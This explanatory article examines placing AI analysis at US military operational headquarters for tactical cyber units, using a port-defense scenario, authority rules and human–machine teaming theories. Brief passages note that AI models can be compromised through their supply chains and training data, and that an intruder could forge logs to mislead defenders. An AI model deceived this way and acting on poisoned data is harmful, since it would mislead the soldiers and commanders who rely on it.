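# AI Analysis at Operational Headquarters and Human–Machine Teaming in Military Cyber Operations

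## Levels of command, cyber units and human–machine teams

In military cyber operations, armed forces protect their own computer networks and spy on, disrupt or damage an opponent's. These operations produce far more logs, alerts and reports than analysts can read, so armed forces have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to read some of them. Bass and Shives, in *Expanding Tactical Cyber Operations for Information-Age Warfare*, propose using AI this way at headquarters in the middle of the chain of command, which would send the results to small units to check and act on.

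Most of the public evidence on the subject comes from the United States or NATO, so the American structure is the easiest for an outsider to describe. Much of the research on analysts and their tools comes from civilian security work.

### Three levels of command

Armed forces usually divide command into three levels. At the strategic level, national leaders set aims and decide what they will risk to achieve them. At the operational level, headquarters turn those aims into campaigns, choosing which operations to run, in what order and with which forces. At the tactical level, units carry out single tasks or engagements. *Strategic Cyberspace Operations Primer* (Hillebrand and Ault, 2023), a US Army War College teaching text, describes the job of the operational level as translating national guidance into specific activities.

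Moving an army overseas, for example, depends on networks that an opponent can reach. Abdullah (2025) recalls in *Pulling the Thread* that malicious software a Russian group had aimed at Ukraine spread to the shipping company Maersk in 2017. It halted the company's operations across 76 ports and nearly 800 ships, and Maersk lost over $300 million. More recently, Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, has broken into the networks of American infrastructure operators, including some in Guam, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a crisis.

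A tank division that may have to cross an ocean at short notice illustrates the three levels of command. At the strategic level, leaders decide that the country must be able to make such a move and that defending the networks behind it deserves scarce people and money. They do not choose which servers to defend. The operational work falls to a headquarters such as Army Cyber Command. According to Abdullah, it helps the commands responsible for the move to trace their "mission threads", meaning every activity from one end of the mission to the other, and to identify the critical systems. Those commands then submit requests for protection, and Army Cyber Command draws up plans that match the requests to its resources. The tactical work begins when sensors at the port's military terminal detect signs of an intruder. A team of specialists connects remotely or travels to the port, finds the intruder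 and helps the local staff to clean and restore the network.

Abdullah also describes a gap in knowledge between the levels. Operational planners tend to overlook the networks, while technical staff are often unfamiliar with the mission. An alert from an ordinary-looking scheduling server is serious if the tanks cannot be loaded without it, but only someone who understands both the network and the mission can recognize this. If a private port company owns the server, responsibility may lie with federal law enforcement or homeland security agencies, and Abdullah warns that this division of authority affects how quickly anyone can respond.

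### American cyber forces

*DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, gives the clearest public account of which organizations work at each level of command. It places US Cyber Command at the strategic level. The command supports other military commanders with cyber operations, defends the Defense Department's networks and defends the country against major cyberattacks. Its commander also runs the National Security Agency, the country's signals intelligence service.

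Six headquarters under Cyber Command make up the operational level. One leads the Cyber National Mission Force, which works against foreign hackers who threaten the United States. Another, the Cyber Defense Command, runs and defends the department's networks. The other four are the Joint Force Headquarters-Cyber, which support the commanders responsible for particular regions or functions. The head of each Joint Force Headquarters-Cyber also leads a service cyber command, either Army Cyber Command or its Navy, Marine Corps or Air Force counterpart. GAO's data date from the turn of 2025, but *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (Rudd, 2026), the Cyber Command head's Senate testimony, lists the same six headquarters.

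The tactical level consists of the Cyber Mission Force, a pool of teams that the services staff and Cyber Command employs. Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026) distinguishes four types:

- National mission teams watch foreign hackers and block their attacks on the country.
- Combat mission teams conduct cyber operations for regional and other military commanders.
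- Cyber protection teams defend military networks and priority missions. The specialists at the port would be one of these.
- Support teams supply analysis and planning to the national and combat mission teams.

The force reached full strength in 2018 with 133 teams and around 6,200 people, about 47 to a team. In 2022 the department gained authority to add up to 14 more teams. The force is a small part of the roughly 61,000 military and civilian staff that GAO counted in organizations that conduct cyber operations. About three quarters of those staff work in units that the services keep under their own control, and many of these units run and secure networks day to day.

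This arrangement may not last. In June 2026, an expert commission recommended a separate cyber service, starting with about 20,000 active-duty personnel. Novelly (2026) reported in *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate* that an amendment to create one under the Army narrowly failed that same month.

### Where cyber units fit the levels badly

The Army treats the levels as concepts without fixed boundaries, so some overlap is normal. Its revised operations manual now has four levels because it splits the strategic level into national and theater parts, according to the U.S. Army's *Operations Change the Army's Approach to Sustainment*. *Operational Levels of Cyber Intelligence*, by Mattern, Felker and colleagues, finds that the activities of the three levels of cyber intelligence also often overlap in practice. A writer in Military Strategy Magazine, citing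 the strategist Edward Luttwak, argues that cyberspace compresses some aspects of the hierarchy.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge the problem in American joint doctrine, the official guidance that all the services share. The last edition known to be public is their *Cyberspace Operations* (2018). A newer one replaced it in December 2022, and DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines expeditionary cyberspace operations* (2023) is based on a copy its reporter saw. In the 2018 edition, the Joint Chiefs observed that cyber forces can act globally and within one theater at the same time, and that traditional command structures have to adapt. They allowed for two separate chains of command that coordinate with each other. At the port, for example, cleaning the network is a local job, but the same intruder may be inside fifty other networks, and a hasty clean-up of one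 could alert him in the rest.

Distance means little here, too. A team can often do its work from another continent, so "tactical" describes the task and not the place.

Authority fits the levels of command worst. DefenseScoop noted that the highest levels of government have traditionally kept the power to launch cyber effects, so a team may do tactical work and still wait for a strategic decision. The usual remedy is delegated authority, which lets a lower commander approve an operation without asking a higher one, but it has not always reached far down. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes a classified 2018 policy that reportedly sped up the process by delegating certain powers to the Secretary of Defense, who is only one step below the president.

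Expeditionary cyber units fit the three levels much better. The Army's 11th Cyber Battalion trains and deploys teams that carry cyber and electronic warfare equipment into the field. Ceder (2026), in *US Army to stand up second expeditionary cyber battalion in coming months*, reported that the battalion was producing cyber effects by radio for the task force on the southern US border, as directed by the division commander there. A battalion that takes its orders from a division looks like any other tactical unit. The term "tactical cyber unit" therefore covers two rather different groups: a protection team inside a friendly network, with plenty of data and good connections, and soldiers near a target, who may have little of either. The two groups would need different things from a headquarters and would differ in how much they could check of what it gave them.

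### Offense, defense and the sorting of alerts

Offensive cyber operations project power into networks that belong to others, either by exploitation (gaining access, gathering information) or by attack. Defensive cyber operations respond to a specific threat that is under way or imminent. Most of GAO's examples take place inside the military's own networks, such as closing a router port that an intruder is using, but a defensive operation can also reach outside them, for instance to counter a large group of hijacked computers. The US military has a third category for the routine work of securing and maintaining networks against threats in general.

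Defense depends on triage, which means sorting alerts that need attention from those that do not. Suppose sensors at the port raise 10,000 alerts in a day, and a real intruder caused 100 of them. An AI filter flags 400 alerts, of which 80 are real. The other 320 are false positives, and the 20 real alerts it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged alerts that are real, here 80 out of 400. Recall is the share of real alerts that the filter flagged, here 80 out of 100.

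A stricter setting of the same filter might give these results:

| Setting | Flagged | Real among them | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 400 | 80 | 320 | 20 | 20% | 80% |
| Stricter | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60% | 60% |

The stricter setting produces 280 fewer false alarms but misses 20 more signs of the intruder. Which setting is better depends on how many people the team has and what the intruder could do. Overall accuracy does not help in choosing, because real threats are so rare that a filter that never flagged anything would sort 99% of alerts correctly, compared with 96.6% for the looser filter.

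Precision is also much easier to measure than recall. The team can investigate its 400 flagged alerts and count the real ones. The 20 real alerts that the filter missed are among the 9,600 it dropped, so an analyst who sampled those at random would have to read about 480 to expect to find one. If the dropped alerts stay at a distant headquarters, the team cannot sample them.

Civilian analysts who monitor company networks do the same kind of sorting, so studies of them are relevant to military cyber operations, though the two settings differ. For example, before acting in an opponent's network, military planners have to consider whether the action would expose an intelligence source, which company analysts don't have to do.

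### People and machines on one task

A human–machine team consists of people and AI systems that share a task and depend on each other's work. The filter and the specialists at the port form such a team, even if they are a thousand miles apart. An AI agent goes beyond sorting and takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. Given a flagged alert, an agent might search the logs for related activity, compare a suspicious file with known malware and write a rule that blocks the sender.

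With a human in the loop, a person must approve that rule before the agent applies it. With a human on the loop, the agent applies it by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The same system can use both arrangements, blocking a single outside address by itself but needing approval to disconnect the server that schedules the loading of ships. Commanders are still working out which actions should need approval. In *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, Ceder (2026) quotes the head of Army Cyber Command saying that his headquarters revisits the question daily and weekly.

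A person can approve a machine's output without checking it. A single analyst who had to rule on all 400 flagged alerts in an eight-hour shift would have 72 seconds for each. Under such pressure, people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, the filter flags a harmless update to the cargo software, the analyst does not open the logs that would clear it, and the port loses its loading system for a day. In an error of omission, a person misses something the machine did not flag. For example, the intruder's logins are in the logs on the analyst's own screen, but the analyst does not look at them because no alert appears.

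An analyst can make either error only if the logs were available to check. A team that receives only the filter's results may miss the same intruder without any bias, because the logs never reached it. Training might persuade an analyst to open logs that are already on the screen, but it doesn't help a team whose headquarters never sent them.

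## The proposal to process data at operational headquarters and act in small units

Archie Bass and Timothy Shives, of the Naval Postgraduate School in California, published *Expanding Tactical Cyber Operations for Information-Age Warfare* in the proceedings of a 2026 conference. They argue that the United States keeps too much of its cyber power at the strategic level. A strategic cyber weapon usually fits one target and works once, because the victim repairs the flaw after seeing it, so leaders rarely want to use one. Meanwhile, opponents compete over information every day. In one dataset they cite, 61% of cyber incidents since 2000 were espionage. They also draw on cyber persistence theory, which holds that a state must stay in constant contact with its opponents to be secure. They propose giving small, scattered units the tools and permission to act on information before it goes out of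 date.

Bass and Shives propose putting the AI that supports these units at operational headquarters because headquarters have the electrical power, connections and physical protection that AI processing needs. Headquarters can also draw on information systems that a small unit lacks.

Much of the rest comes from *Bitskrieg* (2021), a book by the strategist John Arquilla. Bass and Shives take from it the claim that cyberspace favors the attacker and the idea of small units that "swarm" an opponent from many directions. They also quote Arquilla on getting information quickly to troops at the front. They cite nobody for putting the AI at operational headquarters, so that idea appears to be their own.

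### From sensor to action

Suppose the tank division has crossed the ocean and will reach an allied port in three days. Eight soldiers have spread out across farmland 30 kilometers from the port to protect its military network. They transmit as little as possible, because an opponent who detects a signal may fire at its source. The port's logs travel by cable to an operational headquarters far to the rear.

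The chain starts with collecting data, which Bass and Shives want from all the usual kinds of intelligence and from the scattered units. In the example, the port's sensors record 2 million events overnight. At 2:14 a technician's account logs in to the server that controls the fuel pumps, which it has never done at night before. It copies a file there, and the server then contacts an address outside the port. Around the same time, someone enters eleven wrong passwords on the backup generator's controller. The logs don't show whether the technician was at work that night, which would be useful to know.

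At headquarters, AI categorizes the data and puts it in order. It pools the port's events with those of 29 similar sites, 60 million in all, and flags 900. Headquarters can also see that the same outside address appeared in an air base's logs three weeks earlier, which the port could not have known. The AI combines the login, the file and the address into one case. It drops the eleven wrong passwords, since people mistype passwords at all thirty sites every day.

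Next, analysts examine the account of events that the AI has built. Bass and Shives want this to replace "brute-force analysis of raw data". They expect the models to absorb biases and connect unrelated things, so the analysts have to check that the AI has not given important intelligence too much or too little weight. In the example, the AI produces a two-page account with 40 events as evidence. It concludes with high confidence that an intruder has stolen the technician's password and is preparing to stop the pumps, and that the same group broke into the air base. The analyst opens ten of the 40 events and discovers that the outside address belongs to a hosting company with hundreds of customers. That weakens the link to the air base, so she lowers the confidence to "moderate". She also adds the ships' arrival date from a planning system. She does not see the wrong passwords, because they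 are not in the account.

Headquarters then sends the unit a shortened version. For messages between units, Bass and Shives recommend radio links that are hard to detect but carry little data, and a unit in hiding would need a similar link to receive messages from headquarters. At 2,400 bits a second, sending the port's logs for that night, about two gigabytes, would take 77 days. A 500-character message takes less than two seconds. It has room for the account name, the server, the outside address, the times, the ships' arrival date and the word "moderate", but not for the analyst's reason, so the soldiers cannot tell whether she was unsure that there was an intruder or only unsure who it was.

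The unit now verifies the report. Two soldiers drive to the port, connect their equipment to the network and find the copied file. The foreman tells them that the technician has been on leave for a week, so someone else must have used the account. No one at headquarters could have learned this from the logs. But because the message named the pump server, the soldiers examine it and not the generator.

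Finally, the soldiers use their delegated authority to disable the account and restore a clean copy of the pump software. They also want to knock out the server behind the outside address, which relays the intruder's commands from a third country. Bass and Shives would have commanders delegate some such decisions in advance. Whether or not the soldiers knock out the server, the intruder can still cut power to the pumps when the ships arrive if he guessed the generator's password on the twelfth try.

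### Problems with the chain

Bass and Shives warn that interpretation takes longer as an analyst gets further from the source, and conclude that analysts should work close to it. But in the next part of the paper, they put the AI and the analysts who check it at a distant headquarters. The best defense of this arrangement is that sorting and interpreting are different jobs. Finding one address in the logs of thirty sites requires having all the logs in one place, and a computer can do this equally well from far away. Interpretation needs local knowledge, such as knowing about the technician's leave, so the chain returns to the port for it.

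This defense justifies sorting the data at headquarters, but not writing the account of events there. By the time the message leaves headquarters, the AI has inferred what the intruder wants and an analyst has approved the account, so much of the interpretation has already happened far from the port, and the soldiers receive a conclusion to confirm. Sending the soldiers the linked facts without the account would fit Bass and Shives's principle better.

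A second difficulty is that Bass and Shives want American forces to become comfortable with limited communications, but the small units they propose would rely on a headquarters for much of their information. An opponent could jam the radio or cut the cable from the port, most likely when the fighting is heaviest. Limited communications may still be enough, because the message in the example is tiny and a unit can receive it without transmitting anything that gives away its position. If the link fails, the unit still has the last report and its orders.

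That works for messages to the unit but less well for messages from it. The soldiers have to transmit to ask why the analyst's confidence was only moderate, or to send data they have collected that headquarters should compare with other sites. Bass and Shives suggest that each unit's specialists condense data before sending it to other units. If they also condensed what they sent to headquarters, headquarters could not check what they had left out.

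The omissions are harder to repair, because the soldiers can test every statement in the message but cannot learn about the generator from it. But every intelligence staff leaves things out, and a small team without AI would leave out far more. A soldier who read one event per second without sleeping would need 23 days to read the port's 2 million events. The AI's omissions should therefore be compared with what an overloaded team would have missed, and the AI may well have missed less.

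Even so, the human check cannot do all that Bass and Shives expect. They want analysts to notice when the AI has undervalued something important, but also to work from the AI's account instead of the raw data. An analyst working this way can catch an undervalued fact only if the AI included it. A partial remedy, which Bass and Shives do not propose, would be to keep the dropped events in a searchable store. The analyst or the soldiers could then ask for anything odd on the port's other controllers in the past two days, and a reply reporting the eleven wrong passwords would fit into another short message.

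The study also did not test the chain. It relies entirely on published literature, doctrine and other public sources, and does not estimate how much time the arrangement would save or how many intrusions it would miss. It does not explain how a unit should verify a report, or who decides if the unit and the headquarters disagree. A short conference paper can reasonably propose an idea for others to test, and armed forces already use versions of most of the parts. But success with the parts would not prove much about the whole, because several of the losses in the example occur in the handovers between steps. A useful trial would plant the same intrusions several times, with the AI at headquarters in some runs and with the units in others, and would measure both the time taken and the number of intrusions missed.

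The commands that would have to run such a system have open questions about it. In Air University's *Implementing AI/ML Tool Suites for Cyber and Information Operations*, staff from the 16th Air Force, the Air Force's cyber command, ask researchers which AI tools their command needs and which controls would keep people in charge of the effects. In Air University's *Integrating Information Advantage at the Tactical Edge*, Army Cyber Command asks how doctrine, organization and equipment should change to bring cyber operations into corps and smaller units. The Army has worked on this for some time, and RAND, a research organization, wrote a strategy for tactical cyber operations, including offensive ones, at Army Cyber Command's request.

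### National centers and the tactical edge

Bass and Shives's four reasons explain why the AI should not be located with a small unit, but not why it should be at an operational headquarters rather than a national center, which probably has at least as much power, protection and connectivity, and wider access to other systems.

The main argument for a national center is its access to data. Rudd told the Senate that the advantage goes to the side that can quickly take in masses of data, build models from it and update them at scale. Cyber Command works closely with the National Security Agency, and Rudd testified that nothing could replace the intelligence collected under Section 702, a law that allows the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. Cyber Command also exchanges information with more than a hundred companies, and in 2025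 its teams went on more than two dozen missions to hunt for intruders on other countries' networks. With one of these sources, a national center might identify the outside address in the port's logs within minutes, while an operational headquarters might never have seen that address.

A national center also has the money to keep its systems running under attack, which Rudd described as a goal. But if every unit relied on one central model, an opponent who corrupted it could mislead them all at once. In the testimony *On CYBERCOM Posture*, Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, warned that AI models can be compromised at every point in their supply chains, starting with the training data.

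Bass and Shives do not make the best argument for the operational level, which is that an operational headquarters plans the campaign, so its staff know that the fuel pumps matter this week because the ships are coming. A national center has to rank the port's network against every other network it watches, and its analysts may not know about the ships. But this advantage depends on cyber specialists and planners working together. Shives, Stegner and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Cyber in Multi-domain Operations*, find that NATO does not consistently include cyber capabilities when it carries out operations at this level, particularly when it selects and assigns targets.

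An operational headquarters is also not necessarily closer to the source. Cyber Command is in Maryland and Army Cyber Command is in Georgia, so both are about equally far from a port in the Pacific. Army Cyber Command already has something close to the proposed system. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), an article from the command's own staff, describes Gabriel Nimbus, a platform that holds huge amounts of Army network data, and NimbusAI, which searches it. An officer there explained that soldiers now start from "an already-identified threat" and decide how to intercept it, instead of digging through data to find one. That saves them a great deal of work, but a soldier who starts from an identified threat has the same trouble with the generator as the team at the port.

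Processing data at the tactical edge, with the unit itself, would avoid part of this trouble. *Accelerating Defensive Cyber Operations By Leveraging Commercial Technology* (Morgan, 2026) describes a kit that fits in an aircraft's overhead compartment. Cyber protection teams can assemble it and tap into a network in under 20 minutes, according to Morgan, who handles public affairs for the Army office that supplies it. The Army introduced the kit in 2019 and released a version with more computing power in 2024. A team with this kit at the port would have all two gigabytes of logs, and software on the kit could search them without a radio link. The team would have a fair chance of noticing the wrong passwords because no data from other sites would make them look ordinary.

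Captain Zachary Szewczyk, an Army cyber officer, argued for using AI in ordinary units in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. He complained that intelligence reports on hostile servers often arrive far too late to be useful. If units trained models to recognize such servers and ran the models on live data, they could find new servers without waiting for a report. Szewczyk had also used language models to write more than 600 guides for investigating different kinds of attack in a few hours. He was writing when Llama 3, an open model from 2024, was still new, and he believed units already had the resources for this.

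Szewczyk's own work also shows how hard it is to do without a center. He had access to hundreds of billions of new records a day, far more than any portable kit could hold, so someone had to store them elsewhere and give him a connection. The 179th Cyber Protection Team used Google's Gemini in training to organize data and draft defense plans, and soldiers reviewed everything it produced, according to DVIDS's *179th Cyber Protection Team Integrates Artificial Intelligence into Defensive Cyber Operations Training*. Those soldiers were on the team, but Gemini normally runs in a data center.

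Specialists may be scarcer than computers, and a headquarters can share one expert among thirty sites. Bass and Shives want intelligence and cyber specialists in every small unit, but Rudd told senators that the existing cyber force is too small for the threats it faces.

For the port, splitting the analysis between locations would probably work better than doing it all in one. Software on the team's kit could read all the local logs, while a headquarters compared them with logs from other sites and passed on what national agencies knew. Soldiers who operate near an opponent's network cannot plug a kit into it and collect everything, so they need the feed from headquarters most, although they are also the least able to check it.

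### Who may approve a cyber operation

The soldiers at the port can disable an account without permission from Washington because those who run and defend a military network may act inside it. The Army has recently given some field commanders more control of their own networks. Breaking Defense's *Army giving corps commanders more cyber terrain powers* (2025) describes a pilot project that began with the XVIII Airborne Corps. Previously, a corps commander often had to ask a program office for permission to change network equipment, or the Department of the Army for permission to take it overseas. Now the commander can make many of these decisions and accept the risk, though some critical vulnerabilities must still go to a higher headquarters.

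The memorandum behind the project, the U.S. Army's *Authorizing Officials for Operational and Tactical Enclaves* (2025), bars corps commanders from accepting risks outside their own firewall and from delegating their authorization decisions further. A corps has tens of thousands of soldiers, so these decisions are made far above the level of an eight-person team. The commanders' authority covers only the security of the Army's own systems and does not permit attacks on servers abroad.

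The relay server in the third country falls under different rules. The U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* allows the Secretary of Defense to conduct operations in cyberspace "when appropriately authorized", including outside areas of open hostilities. Congress did not specify in that section how far down the Secretary may delegate the decision. It did define clandestine cyber operations as ones that the President or the Secretary has authorized, for example as part of a military plan that either has approved. Those operations count as traditional military activities, so they are exempt from the stricter rules for covert action. A secret operation authorized only by a battalion commander might not qualify. The Secretary must also brief the defense committees in Congress every quarter on the military's cyber operations.

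Under another law, from December 2022, the President may authorize the Secretary, acting through the head of Cyber Command, to respond in foreign networks if a foreign power is carrying out sustained cyberattacks on the government or critical infrastructure.

Most of the working rules are in National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, a classified 2018 policy. A Joint Staff official quoted by the Congressional Research Service said that it delegated to the Secretary of Defense "certain cyberspace authorities to do cyber effects operations for a particular mission". The wording suggests that permission is given for one mission at a time. The public does not know how much of this authority the Secretary has passed on to Cyber Command or the headquarters below it.

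Politicians have argued over the memorandum ever since. In 2022 the Biden administration considered taking back some of the delegated power and adding oversight. Representative Mike Gallagher objected that the military needed the speed for urgent operations, according to WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher urges President to preserve National Security Policy Memorandum-13*. Before taking office in 2025, Sutton promised to reassess the memorandum and the related legislation, according to The Record's *DOD cyber policy nominee vows to 'revaluate' offensive cyber guardrails*. Her office supervises policy but has no authority over operational matters in the chain of command.

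The White House then published a new national cyber strategy on March 6, 2026. Rudd told the Senate that it gives cyber forces "additional operational latitude", but did not explain who may now approve what. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that each of its six pillars mirrors earlier government policy. In August 2026, the law firm Wiley Rein's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026) still described the 2018 memorandum as the basis for approving the military's offensive operations. The new memorandum it explains lets private companies act against foreign criminal groups with the approval of the Justice and Homeland Security departments, outside the military chain of command.

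On the public record, approval for an attack on the relay server starts with the President or the Secretary, and nothing published gives a small unit standing permission to make that decision. Bass and Shives want "selected authorities" to move down to the operational and tactical levels, but don't say which ones. They are specific only about deception, where they want tactical units to approve measures such as decoys, false signals and misinformation about their own plans. For other operations, a unit would follow the commander's intent, a short statement of purpose that lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. The commander might tell the eight soldiers to keep the fuel flowing until the ships have unloaded, and allow them to disable any server that attacks the port as long as it is on the opponent's territory. That rule would not allow them to disable the relay in the third country.

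Bass and Shives call for new joint doctrine to put the proposal into effect. Doctrine describes how forces should use their authority but cannot give them more, so the Secretary would also have to sign a new delegation, and might need a new memorandum from the President first.

There are good reasons for caution. An American intelligence agency may already be watching the relay server, and an attack on it would end the surveillance. The third country may be an ally. Even under the new program against criminals, officials have to coordinate each operation with the State Department, the military and the intelligence agencies, among others. A small unit that avoids transmitting cannot easily make such inquiries, so either someone else must make them in advance or the unit must act without knowing the answers. Bass and Shives's evidence about single-use weapons also counts against their proposal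 here. If a unit uses a rare software flaw to solve a local problem, the opponent may repair the flaw everywhere, and then other commanders can no longer use it.

These objections are weaker against tools whose effects are local and brief. *Cyber Effects in Warfare* (2024) draws on the scholar Daniel Moore's distinction between presence-based operations, which begin with a long intrusion into a network, and event-based operations, in which troops in the field use a tool for an immediate local effect. A division commander can judge the effects of jamming a drone's radio link much better than those of disabling a server abroad. The Army already has such equipment. The U.S. Army's *Secretary of the Army sees future of cyber warfare, AI integration* (2026) shows the Beast, a portable device that tactical units can use to jam and intercept signals and carry out some cyber operations. Szewczyk,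 however, doubted that AI would make offensive cyber operations relevant at the tactical level at all.

Delegating to a lower commander is also different from delegating to a machine. Cyber Command is testing different degrees of human oversight for its AI but has ruled out fully autonomous use, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Congress has asked for evidence on who should command. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* notes that the act requires the department to hold tabletop exercises comparing different ways of commanding and controlling cyber operations.

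## Theories of what machines should do and what people must decide

Bass and Shives assign the sorting to machines and the action to soldiers, but offer no general rule for dividing the work. Other researchers have proposed several rules, and a single decision at the port shows where those rules differ.

Suppose the eight soldiers have just received the message about the pump server and have not yet driven to the port. They could ask the port's staff to isolate the server from the rest of the network. An intruder would lose access to it, but the fuel would stop for 12 hours while the staff switched to manual control. If the server stays connected and there is an intruder, assume he will ruin the pump software and stop the fuel for 60 hours. The AI at headquarters estimates a 30% chance that there is an intruder.

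### Stages and levels of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For the choice of action, they use a ten-point scale that Sheridan helped devise in the 1970s. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if a person approves, so there is a human in the loop. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action, which is close to having a human on the loop. At level 10 the computer acts alone and ignores the person.

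At the port, a designer might automate the gathering and analysis almost completely, since nobody can read 2 million events. The AI could recommend isolating the server, a soldier could decide, and software could then cut the connection on a single command. The designer would judge this arrangement mainly by its effects on people, such as their workload and understanding of the situation. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes human work rather than simply reducing it. Soldiers who stop reading logs, for instance, will be out of practice when the AI fails.

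The scheme probably does not predict much about real operators. In an exchange with another researcher, David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models of this type may not describe how people behave in complex systems. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. The scheme is still useful as a checklist, because it makes a designer think about each stage separately.

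At the port, though, the stages are hard to keep separate. The computer cannot act without a soldier's approval, so she appears to control the decision, but the AI's analysis has already limited her choice to the pump server and left out the generator. A designer could reduce this problem by having the AI send her the best evidence against its own account, or a list of the other controllers with odd activity. A designer who asked only who approves the action would not see the need for either.

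### Prediction and judgment

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) draw on economics and break a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction uses data to estimate something unknown, such as whether an intruder controls the server. Georgia Tech, where Lindsay teaches, summarizes judgment as determining the best way to act in line with goals and values. Machine learning has made prediction easier, and when something becomes easier to get, the things people need to use with it become more valuable, in this case good data and clear judgment.

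Simple arithmetic shows the difference between prediction and judgment. Isolating the server is certain to delay fuel by 12 hours. Leaving it connected delays fuel by 60 hours with probability *p*, or 60*p* hours on average. If every hour of delay matters equally, the soldiers should isolate the server whenever 60*p* is more than 12, or *p* is above 20%. The AI's estimate is 30%, so they should isolate it.

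Now suppose the tanks need the fuel tonight to stop an attack, so a 12-hour delay would be as disastrous as a 60-hour one. Isolating the server guarantees a disastrous delay, while leaving it connected gives a 70% chance of avoiding one, so the soldiers should leave it connected. The prediction is still 30%, but the commander's view of how much harm a delay would do has changed, and that view could not have come from network data.

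Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that the right split depends on how good the data are and how hard the judgment is:

| | Clear judgment | Difficult judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **Good data** | The machine can decide | The machine predicts and a person decides |
| **Poor data** | Automation is premature | A person decides |

Blocking a known malicious address on the port's guest wireless network belongs in the top left. The pump server belongs in the top right if the logs are sound. If the intruder has tampered with them, the server moves to the bottom right, and the 30% figure is of very little use.

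The abstract, reprinted in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022), also predicts that data and judgment will become attractive targets. An intruder who cannot damage the pumps might forge a few suspicious logins so that the defenders stop the fuel themselves. In an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), Goldfarb and Lindsay called human judgment both an organizational strength and a strategic liability.

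AI has improved a great deal since 2022, which complicates the theory. A current language model could read the division's orders, work out that tonight's deadline matters more than the total delay, and recommend leaving the server connected, which looks like judgment. Goldfarb and Lindsay could answer that the model is only predicting what the commander wants, which works if the orders cover the situation. But two competent commanders might still disagree about how much risk to take with the fuel, and then there is no correct answer for the model to predict. This answer is fair, but it changes the reason for keeping a person. The commander decides because she is responsible for the division, and she might do so even if the model's recommendations were usually as good as hers.

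The prediction itself also depends on judgment. Whoever chose between the looser and stricter settings of the alert filter, possibly an engineer who has never heard of the port, decided how many missed intruders to accept for each false alarm avoided.

### Interdependence and adjustable autonomy

Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, think designers should work out what the human and the machine need from each other before dividing up the work. They want each partner to be able to see what the other is doing (observability), anticipate it (predictability) and influence it (directability).

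For the pump server, the soldiers need to know why the analyst lowered her confidence to "moderate". Headquarters needs to know that the technician is on leave, which would raise the 30% a lot and might prompt a search for his account at the other 29 sites. The soldiers also need a way to redirect that search. A scheme that gave analysis to the AI and action to the soldiers could leave out all of these exchanges, although they might matter more than who carries out the action.

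The exchanges take time and attention, and a unit in hiding can barely transmit. Designers only need to support the exchanges that could change the decision, although interdependence could easily be used to justify sending everyone everything. The note "Moderate: address is shared by hundreds of customers" is about 50 characters and would have fitted into the original message.

A related idea is to change the machine's authority as conditions change. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, built a mathematical model of this. In it, the AI's authority grows with the operator's trust and with how far the operator and the AI share a picture of the situation. It shrinks when the surroundings become more uncertain. With the weights they chose, the formula is:

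change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

They tried the model on an imaginary cyberattack that would disable a coastal city's air defenses for an hour but might also cut off hospital data and disrupt shipping control. For the first 30 minutes of planning, the human and the AI learned from each other and the AI's authority rose. Then trust collapsed faster than oversight could adjust, and the AI abruptly lost its authority. The expected military advantage turned negative, while the expected harm to civilians stayed high.

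The weights help to explain why uncertainty takes so long to reduce the AI's authority. Trust started at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, so authority initially rose at a rate of 0.18. If uncertainty had jumped to 1 at that moment, the rate would still have been slightly above zero (0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.25 = 0.0175). Under this formula, uncertainty could not have reduced the AI's authority until trust or shared awareness had also fallen. The model has a separate safeguard for an overloaded operator, but a designer who wanted a quick response to uncertainty would need to give it a much larger weight. Maathuis and Cools chose the numbers themselves and no real operators took part, so the result follows from their assumptions and is not evidence about how teams behave.

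At the port, adjustable authority might let an agent isolate the pump server without asking while the ships are three days away, because the staff could finish the repairs before anyone needed fuel. Once the ships arrived, the agent would have to ask for permission, just when the soldiers were busiest. Maathuis and Cools's model protects an overloaded operator by reducing the AI's authority and slowing the arrival of new tasks, but an intruder would not slow down. A better design would withdraw only the AI's authority to choose actions and let it keep reading and sorting.

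### Humans as handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares a soldier working with AI to the handler of a combat assault dog. The handler cannot see into the dog's mind and does not need to, because long experience has taught him when it is likely to misbehave. Wood, a philosopher, thinks trust in an AI system should also rest on familiarity more than on understanding its inner workings.

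Handlers would be paired with the system early. They would be present while engineers trained it, learn what data went into it and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide when it was safe to "take off the leash". Afterwards, they would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining. They would answer for what the system did. An officer could order a handler to carry out a task with it, but the handler would have to stop if using it would be unlawful.

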